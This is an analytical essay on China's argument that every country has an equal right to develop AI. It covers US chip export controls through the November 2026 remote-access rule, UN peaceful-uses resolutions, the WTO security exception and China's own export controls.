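# China's argument that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and the dispute over export controls

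## What China claims and which restrictions it opposes

China's government holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use artificial intelligence, and that no state may legitimately use its hold over technology to keep another from doing so. It objects mainly to a set of US export controls, which are national laws that forbid companies to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries, firms or uses, or require a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit China's access to the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Chinese officials call this a technology blockade. Western governments reject that term, and US officials describe the controls as focused measures to protect national security.

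The phrase "an equal right to develop AI" can mean a right against interference, which would oblige other countries not to obstruct what a country does with its own means. It can also mean a right to be supplied, which would oblige them to provide the chips or knowledge that the country lacks. A country could have the first right without the second, and much of the dispute over chips depends on which right an export control affects.

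### The text of October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), dated 20 October. It contains eleven proposals. The US government would not object to most of them, such as keeping AI under human control, protecting personal data, testing systems according to their risk, and stopping terrorists from misusing them.

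The fourth proposal is the contentious one. After a preamble on mutual respect, China states that every country, however large or powerful and whatever its social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" for "creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain". In UN debates, "unilateral coercive measures" means economic pressure that one state applies to another without the Security Council's authority. The text does not define "technological monopolies", but the term most likely refers to the dominance of a few American and allied companies in advanced chips and the machines that make them.

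"Obstruct", "barriers" and "disrupting" all describe interference. The same proposal also has a softer passage, in which China calls on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies under open-source terms. In the eleventh proposal, China asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" and for assistance to developing countries. So in the initiative China firmly objects to being blocked and also appeals for help, but it does not state that a country must sell another its best hardware.

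The text mentions neither chips nor the United States. The original US controls, which were a year old when Xi announced the proposals, are enough to explain its language about supply chains. People have also read it as a retort to the tightened chip rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement. But a government is unlikely to draft eleven proposals on AI governance overnight.

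### Chips, licences and the reach of US law

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 do many of these calculations in parallel, and developers wire thousands of chips together into clusters. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 30,000 newer chips. Processing power usually limits training, while running a finished model is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. US rules therefore cover advanced memory as well as processors.

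China makes few AI chips. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that argues against selling American AI chips to China, estimated that Chinese output that year was 1 to 4% of US production. It also wrote that Chinese developers trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. If these estimates are even roughly right, a refusal to sell has real effects, because Chinese companies cannot buy the same quantity at home.

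An exporter shipping a chip abroad first classifies it. The US control list gives each kind of item a code, and advanced AI chips fall mostly under 3A090. The exporter then checks where the chip is going, who will use it and for what, and whether the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered somewhere restricted. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to the bureau, which can approve, refuse or attach conditions.

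Under the October 2023 rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials reviewing licence applications start from a presumption of approval for many destinations. For China, Macau and the rest of "Country Group D:5", the US list of countries under arms embargo, they start from a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement comes close to a ban in practice.

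US export controls would have little effect if they applied only inside the United States, because American companies design most of these chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H100, so a chip could go from Taiwan to Shanghai without passing through the United States.

The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under US export law if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Leading chip factories everywhere use American design software and production machinery, so the rule covers nearly all of them. It can also cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from a foreign factory. US law also covers some foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and it applies to people as well as goods. With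 the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China.

The distinction between the two rights is harder to apply when US controls reach foreign companies. If the US government stops an American company from selling its own product, that resembles a seller declining to supply. Stopping a Taiwanese factory or a Malaysian data centre from dealing with a willing Chinese customer looks much more like the obstruction the initiative describes, although the US answer is that American technology is still changing hands.

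### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first rules came out on 7 October 2022 and took effect in stages over the following two weeks. They restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said a year later that the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Its officials argued that AI models trained on such chips could help to design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons.

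The revision of 17 October 2023 rewrote the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was located elsewhere. The bureau restated this rule on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), evidently because it thought some exporters had missed it.

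On 2 December 2024, the US Department of Commerce extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. According to *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, the changes added eight entries to the control list, revised eight others, and covered more goods made outside the United States.

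The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but the government never enforced it, and since 2025 Washington has allowed sales of some restricted chips to China under conditions. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. This left a large gap in the controls, because a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. The newest rule mainly addresses this kind of remote access.

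### The rule of November 2026

The bureau filed that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for public inspection on 16 November 2026. The rule has two main parts.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. Officials will review applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial for shipping the chips to China itself. Recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use are exempt.

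The second part requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips sold there may end up somewhere forbidden. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and the department has said it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports.

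The rule covers data centres "wherever located". The US arms embargo list determines which customers count, so a data centre in Norway with a big enough Chinese client falls within the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, described this correctly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly located the affected data centres in countries under US arms embargo.

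The dates have also caused confusion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November. The 90-day grace period that several reports mention applies only to data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to such customers before publication. They have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster also notes that the bureau makes "contestable assertions" about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal, so that question may end up in court.

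How much is a "large amount"? The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Institute for Progress gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. So:

- one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

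The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations for the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100. As a check, multiplying 989.5 by 16 again gives 15,832.

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, drawing roughly a megawatt. This is large for a university but tiny for a leading AI company. Colossus had more than 260 times as many H100s and H200s in mid-2025. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. The institute puts Nvidia's GB300 at 60,000 TPP, so about 200 of them reach the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the threshold applies to the total across data centres that share workloads over a network. A Chinese start-up renting a few dozen H100s would be far below the threshold, but a Chinese laboratory training a frontier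 model abroad will need its supplier to hold a licence.

### How Chinese officials have restated the claim

On 1 November 2023, two weeks after Xi's announcement, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the equal-rights claim at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size and scale. A UN General Assembly resolution, 78/311, included part of the argument in July 2024. Xi returned to the theme in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

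China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026, the day after the bureau filed it. The Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

China's core position has hardly changed in three years. It argues that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and it opposes measures that one state imposes alone. Its tone has changed more. In 2023 China criticized countries without naming them and made no threats, but in November 2026 its ministries responded to a specific American regulation and raised the possibility of retaliation.

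Chinese officials now also accuse Washington of "overstretching" national security, meaning that the US government invokes security to justify restrictions whose real purpose is commercial or political. This charge does not appear in the initiative. The phrase comes from the trade dispute, where Chinese ministries had used it against chip controls since 2022, and the argument differs from the one about equal rights. If all countries have an equal right not to be obstructed, the motive for obstructing them hardly matters. But accusing a government of overstretching security implies that security can justify some restrictions, which leaves the question of whether it justifies these ones.

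## China's case and its basis in UN texts and trade law

China concedes that security can justify some export controls. In *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that countries have a "sovereign right to export controls". In its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), the ministry again accepted that states may control dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, "as necessary".

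### The argument step by step

Chinese officials have not set out their case as a formal argument, but one can assemble it from the Initiative and the two ministry papers. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. Countries increasingly need AI for their economic and social development.
2. States are sovereign equals, so each may develop AI by its own efforts and by dealing with willing partners.
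3. Export controls and exclusive technology groups obstruct states that are doing this.
4. A state may obstruct another in this way only on a genuine security ground or with multilateral authority, such as a treaty or a Security Council decision.
5. The US chip controls have neither.
6. So the US chip controls are illegitimate.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but the third depends on what the controls do. In a 2022 submission, about six months before the first chip controls, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained of blocked technology transfer in AI and semiconductors. It also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction" (applying one country's law to conduct abroad) and to political pressure on other countries to stop their companies exporting to China. In 2024, the ministry responded to the point that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade by saying that this 1% consists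 of the most advanced equipment.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written mainly by Chinese researchers, adds that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. But the report also says that such measures have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. If that is right, the controls do not obstruct that spread enough to support China's argument.

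The argument depends most on its second and fourth steps. Under the UN Charter, sovereign equality means that no state has legal authority over another. It does not settle what states owe each other in trade. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The court found that the US trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, but did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. On that view, the United States needs a security justification only where it does more than decline to trade, or where it has promised by treaty to trade.

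The demand for multilateral authority would also be hard to meet. China has a veto in the UN Security Council, so it could block any measure against itself. The main multilateral forum for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of supplier countries that decides by consensus. Russia is a member and has reportedly vetoed recent additions to the group's control lists, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2024). If the United States needed approval from either body, it could probably never restrict chip exports to China.

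China cites the design of the controls and statements by US officials as evidence that the security justification is not genuine. The controls single out a country and cover its civilian companies, yet China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs often points out that the Wassenaar members say their arrangement targets no state and does not impede genuine civil transactions. SIPRI also notes that US officials have described export controls as a way to stay ahead in key technologies. This evidence is awkward for Washington, but it does not prove bad faith, because a government can sincerely want both to deny computing power to a rival's armed forces and to keep its own companies ahead.

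### Withholding and obstructing: three transactions

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell a thousand chips to a company in Shanghai, and the US government refuses the licence. The refusal binds an American company under American law and does not affect anything the Chinese company owns. A right against interference with one's own means therefore does not help the buyer, who wants American goods. China could answer that it is only asking Washington to let a willing seller sell, not asking anyone to supply it. This distinction is real, and it points to an intermediate right, the freedom to buy from anyone who wants to sell. But that freedom would oblige the US government, which is also sovereign, to let its country's most advanced products go abroad, and China would need a treaty to establish such a duty.

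US law can forbid a sale between two foreign parties even when the seller's own government allows it. For example, it can stop a Taiwanese factory from making chips to a Chinese company's design, or a Dutch company from selling a chipmaking machine to a Chinese buyer. China can object to this without claiming that anyone must supply it. The US answer is that American software and tools went into the product, and a seller may attach conditions to what it sells. That answer is convincing when the American contribution is large, but less so when it is a design program that an engineer used once.

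However, the Dutch government has required its own licences for some advanced chipmaking machines since 2023. When it refuses one, it is restricting a domestic company's exports, as the US does with Nvidia, whatever pressure Washington applied beforehand. The sovereignty at stake is also mainly that of the seller's country, so much of the grievance disappears if that country's government agrees with the US controls. And China can hardly appeal to Taiwan's sovereignty, because it denies that Taiwan is sovereign.

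The Malaysian data centre is China's strongest example. Under the November 2026 rule, the owner of chips already installed in Malaysia needs a US licence before taking on a large Chinese customer. The chips stay in Malaysia, the owner wants the business, and the Chinese company imports nothing. The US government is therefore restricting how a foreign owner uses its own machines in another country. The US position is stronger when the chips have not yet been shipped, because the buyer can refuse the conditions and do without the chips.

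China can object to US control over foreign hardware that is already installed, or over deals between foreign companies that their own governments allow, without claiming a right to be supplied. It needs a further argument to challenge the US refusal to license American exports, which keeps Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers.

### From the right to development to "peaceful uses"

China looks for further support in a series of UN texts. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 8 countries abstaining. Article 1 calls development "an inalienable human right" of "every human person and all peoples", and Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". An export ban on a technology that poor countries need could well be such an obstacle.

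But the declaration does not bind states, and it gives the right to persons and peoples, whereas the Initiative claims it for countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs turns this human right into a right of governments when it describes the peaceful use of technology as "the inevitable requirement of all states to realize their right to development".

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does bind its parties. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without interference. The parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, which comes closer to a duty to supply. But SIPRI points out that neither this treaty nor the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which have similar clauses, oblige anyone to transfer technology. Importing countries must also meet conditions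 first. For example, a state that wants sensitive nuclear technology should have effective safeguards in place.

In return for the right to peaceful nuclear energy, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so China is claiming a similar right where no country has yet accepted the obligations. The ministry rejects this reasoning and insists that the right to peaceful use is "not a byproduct" of fulfilling non-proliferation duties, but for nuclear energy the treaty text explicitly ties the right to the promise not to acquire weapons.

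Since 2021 China has tried to broaden the nuclear principle through the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the first resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. In the 2022 resolution of the same title, member states recognised the "inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. This extends the nuclear treaty's wording, which covered only its parties and nuclear energy, to every state and, on its face, every technology.

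China revised the text again in 2024. The draft in the UN General Assembly First Committee's report of the same title (2024) affirms "the equal rights of all States in terms of peaceful uses", which is closer to the Initiative's equal-rights claim than anything in the 2022 text. It also criticizes "undue and increasing" export restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". But China made a concession on supplier groups. In 2022 the Assembly had said that these groups should impose "no restrictions" on peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. The 2024 draft changed this to "no undue restrictions", which gives suppliers room to argue that their restrictions are justified.

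| Vote on the peaceful-uses text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| General Assembly, December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

UN records give the first and third rows in full. For the other two, SIPRI confirms the votes in favour, and the other figures are reported tallies. China has gained support without reducing the opposition. According to SIPRI, seven of the 15 states that newly voted yes in 2024 had abstained in 2022, including Brazil and Colombia. Six had not voted in 2022, and only two, Liberia and Nauru, had voted against.

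India, Mexico, Chile and the Philippines were among the states that abstained on the draft in the First Committee in 2024. The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about export restrictions, the part closest to the chip dispute. It kept the paragraph by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, which was 15 fewer votes in favour than the whole draft received. India voted against the paragraph. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed the draft but abstained on this part. So did Iran, which is under heavy US sanctions, so an abstention does not necessarily mean sympathy with the US position. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand voted to keep the paragraph. All three, like Brazil and Singapore, are on the US list of diversion risks from November 2026.

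A fourth round followed in 2026. The First Committee passed China's draft on 31 October, Beijing time (Yicai, *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*, 2026), and the full Assembly adopted it on 4 December (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, for the state news agency Xinhua, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of a high vote in favour but gave no count. He introduced the subject by citing the rapid development of AI, then condemned the abuse of export controls. Neither the 2022 text nor the 2024 draft mentions AI, so Chinese officials, rather than the Assembly, are the ones applying these texts to chips and models.

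### Resolution 78/311 beside the Initiative

The UN General Assembly addressed AI directly in resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building means the training, infrastructure, finance and technical help that enable a country to develop or use AI. China introduced the resolution nine months after the Initiative, and Chinese diplomats cite it to support their position, so the differences in wording between the two texts matter.

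| Subject | China's Initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" | "Equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI |
| Sharing technology | Share knowledge and release AI technologies under open-source terms | Transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms"; open models bring benefits and risks |
| Intellectual property | Absent from the equal-rights proposal | "Respecting intellectual property rights" |
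| Restrictions | Opposes exclusive groups, supply-chain barriers and unilateral coercive measures | Concern about actions "inconsistent with international law"; nothing on export controls |
| Military AI | Asks countries, especially major ones, for prudence | Outside the resolution's scope |

A government can accuse another of violating a right, but it would find it much harder to bring such a complaint over the equal opportunities that states "should enjoy" under the preamble. The phrase "mutually agreed terms" allows either side to decline, which rules out a right to be supplied. The resolution also excludes military AI, on which the United States bases its defence of the controls. A government could therefore accept the whole resolution and still hold that it must keep advanced chips from China's armed forces.

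Two passages remain useful to Beijing. One expresses concern that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, which looks like a weak version of the Initiative's objection to coercive measures. The other calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the second on the day of adoption, when he told journalists that proposed US limits on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing did not foster an inclusive business environment (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Associated Press).

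The United States co-sponsored the resolution, so it evidently did not think that doing so meant giving up its export controls. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described the resolution as non-binding and "largely symbolic". More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. American negotiators may have struck out the Initiative's harder language, but the final wording alone cannot establish this. China may instead have left that language out from the start to win broad support, and kept its complaint about export restrictions for the peaceful-uses resolutions, where it could accept a divided vote.

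Countries have not agreed on later AI texts as they did in 2024. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). However, several opponents objected to procedure, so the vote is a poor measure of support for equal rights.

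### The WTO complaint and the security exception

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind states on trade, unlike General Assembly resolutions, and offer China a treaty argument it lacks elsewhere. On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls, in dispute DS615. Consultations are the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute.

China relies mainly on two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI bans most export restrictions other than duties and taxes, which comes close to giving buyers in one WTO member the freedom to buy from any willing seller in another. Article I requires a member that gives one country a trade advantage to give it to all members. Licensing rules that treat China more harshly than most other destinations are hard to reconcile with either article, so the dispute would depend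 on whether the security exception in Article XXI covers them.

That article allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade or other goods traded "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States reads "which it considers" as governing the whole provision. On this reading, each member judges for itself whether the exception applies, and once a member invokes it, a WTO panel has nothing left to review.

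WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel ruled that it could decide, as a matter of fact, whether one of the listed circumstances existed. It left the member largely free to judge what was necessary in response, provided the member acted in good faith and its measure had a plausible connection to the security interest it named. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly counted as an emergency. In December 2022, the United States lost two cases on similar reasoning, one on steel and aluminium tariffs and one on origin labels for goods from Hong Kong, because the panels found no emergency grave enough to qualify. China filed its chip complaint three days after the steel ruling.

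Those rulings would help China if Washington relied on general tension between the two countries. The United States would have a stronger defence under the clause on military supply. In the American view, as SIPRI summarises it, every export to China is a potential transfer to its defence industry, because China's policy of military–civil fusion aims to give the armed forces the benefit of civilian technology. A panel would have to decide whether a sale to a commercial AI company is then "indirectly for the purpose of supplying" the military. Sales for a computing cluster that serves a weapons laboratory would clearly meet that test. But the controls also cover sales to a company that trains a shopping assistant, and the word "purpose" would make those restrictions hard to defend. China would have a respectable case but could still lose.

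China has shown little hurry to get a ruling. A complainant may ask for a panel after 60 days of failed consultations, but two years after the filing SIPRI still reported only the request for consultations. A victory might have little effect, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the ruling without legal force, as the United States did with both rulings of December 2022. China may also be reluctant to win a strict reading of Article XXI that other members could later use against its own security measures.

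The complaint is poorly suited to challenging the newest controls. China filed it almost four years before the remote-access rule, and the GATT covers trade in goods, whereas a Malaysian data centre that rents out computing power sells a service. To challenge that rule at the WTO, China would probably have to bring a new claim under its services agreement, which also has a security exception.

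## Western replies and China's answers

Western governments seldom deny that every country has a right to develop AI. They argue that this right does not entitle anyone to American chips, or that some danger outweighs it, and they point out that China also restricts exports.

### Security

US officials base their case on the fact that the same chip can train a translation service or a system for choosing targets. In a January 2025 statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Matthew Borman, then a senior official there, spoke of "the quintessential dual-use nature of artificial intelligence". In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published in the Federal Register the same month, the bureau wrote that China wanted advanced chips and AI to further its goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United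 States". Washington says that, given China's policy of military–civil fusion, it cannot trust a civilian buyer to remain civilian.

There is evidence for some of this. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a July 2025 settlement in which Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, paid the bureau $95 million and admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed technology to developers of supercomputers for China's military. The recipients were already on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to ship to. A US official could conclude that blacklists are too easy to get around and the controls have to cover the whole country, while a Chinese official could conclude that the US already had a law aimed at military buyers and only needed to enforce it.

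The November 2026 rule goes further than the military argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. But in a passage that Johnson quotes, BIS says it wants to hinder companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from using US chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). In 2023 BIS described its target as China's military modernisation and surveillance. Its target is now any Chinese company that trains an advanced model, whatever the model is for. One can defend this on security grounds, since a government could later take over a civilian model, but that defence depends on what a model might do and no longer on evidence about the customer.

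Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry responded to the rule by accusing Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry made the same complaint (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June the ministry had used similar language about US guidance, including "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). Lawyers considered that guidance mostly a clarification of old rules.

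Neither ministry denied that civilian chips could help China's armed forces, but both object to the breadth of the controls. The factual dispute is therefore over how much China's military benefits from chips sold to ordinary companies, which is hard to settle from public evidence. The two governments also disagree in principle about whether the buyer should have to show that a sale is safe, as Washington expects, or the seller's government should have to show that it is dangerous, as Beijing expects.

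### National discretion and non-proliferation

In 2022 governments sent the UN Secretary-General their views on China's first peaceful-uses resolution for a report. The US government wrote that decisions about export licences "are and should remain matters of national security and national discretion". It added that China was asking the UN to solve "a problem that does not exist", because controls affected at most 1% of world trade and officials refused fewer than 10% of licence applications.

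The European Union reported that its members refused 603 exports in 2019, worth 0.02% of everything the EU sold abroad. Controlled goods made up 2.2% of those sales, so the refusals came to roughly 1% of controlled exports. The British government argued that checks on end use give countries the confidence to sell sensitive technology at all, so weaker checks would mean fewer transfers. It also quoted its own 2021 strategy, which called science and technology "an arena of intensifying systemic competition". The quotation is awkward in a defence of non-proliferation, because China's complaint is that Western governments use these controls to compete.

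These figures were fair evidence about export controls in general, but they provide little evidence about chips because all three governments wrote in May 2022, five months before the first chip controls. The United States told the UN that its rules did "not constitute a ban", and by October it had adopted a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China.

The EU also appealed to non-proliferation duties, citing the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties and Security Council resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state actors. None of these obliges anyone to withhold AI chips from China, which the nuclear treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. The US may still choose not to sell the chips.

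China accepts that states have discretion over exports but wants to limit how they use it. In Huang's *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers*, the Chinese diplomat Geng Shuang says that the existing control mechanisms had "good original intentions" but that states often abuse them. In its 2022 submission, China proposed that exporters, importers and users negotiate control lists together, and that the General Assembly explore a universal regime. In a submission dated the following month, the US argued that replacing the existing supplier groups with a new body to approve licences would "substitute multilateral judgments for national decisions".

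But the principle that each state decides its own exports also counts against some US controls. Australia, which chairs a group of countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials, told the UN that no member could "veto or dictate another's export decisions". The United States comes close to doing that when it applies its law to goods made elsewhere. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for shipping sensors and car software to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Bosch had exported the goods from outside the United States, and BIS itself noted that the sensors had many consumer uses. Under the principle of national choice, Germany would presumably have decided whether Bosch could ship them.

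### China's own export controls

The charge of inconsistency is easy to document, because China has expanded its own controls quickly.

| Date | Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | General ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; ban on all dual-use items to US military users | General ban on hold until 27 January 2027; military ban in force |
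| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities; closer checks on 20 others | Announced 29 June |
| October 2026 | Draft limits on exporting 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI | Consultation ended 15 November |
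| October 2026 | New or revised controls on tunnel-boring machines, dredgers and some drones | In force since 18 November |
| November 2026 | Controls on items for legged robots | Start on 29 December |

Rare earths are metals needed for strong magnets, among other things. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of world refining above 90%, so a Chinese licence requirement can hurt foreign industry much as an American one hurts Chinese AI companies. China's legal grounds also resemble Washington's. In *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) cited national security and national interests, along with China's Export Control Law and its regulations on dual-use items. It justified the robot controls by pointing to reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to *China to impose export controls on certain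 legged robot-related items* (2026). For the drones and tunnelling machines, it cited dual use and international practice (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026; Xinhua, *China imposes export controls on tunnel boring machines, adjusts dredger-related measures*, 2026).

The October 2025 notice is the closest parallel to the chip controls. The law firm Jones Day noted in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) that this was the first time China had claimed authority over foreign-made rare-earth goods. Mayer Brown, in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), found the notice's wording similar to that of the US rules on foreign products. The notice also provided for case-by-case review of exports meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China has therefore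 adopted the "long-arm jurisdiction" it condemns, although it has since suspended the notice.

Chinese officials say their controls differ in kind. In October 2025 MOFCOM said they were "not export bans" and that every compliant application for civil use could get approval. It accused Washington of a double standard, noting that the US control list has over 3,000 items and China's about 900. The number of items is a poor measure of how much a list restricts, since one entry can cover a whole industry. Some of China's measures are also bans. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) says the 2024 notice generally prohibited exports of the listed items to one country, the United States. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) calls the restrictions on the 20 Japanese entities "absolute export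 prohibitions".

China's better answer is that it was retaliating. According to Mayer Brown, a ministry spokesman presented China's October 2025 export controls partly as a response to new US restrictions. A government can object to such controls and still use them when another country has used them first. But if retaliation is the real reason, China is also invoking security for a purpose other than security, which is what it accuses Washington of doing.

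The draft on technology exports matters most for the equal-rights claim because it covers AI itself. According to Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. It would restrict exports of design technology for AI chips built in stacked layers. It exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. The Commerce Ministry says the draft "does not target any specific country, region or entity", China Daily reported in *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

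A country that restricts its own technology in this way can still oppose interference with others. It cannot easily claim that others have a right to be supplied, or that a willing seller must be free to sell. The consistency reply therefore defeats the broad reading of China's claim. It doesn't show that the US chip controls are justified, since both governments could be in the wrong.

### The danger of advanced AI

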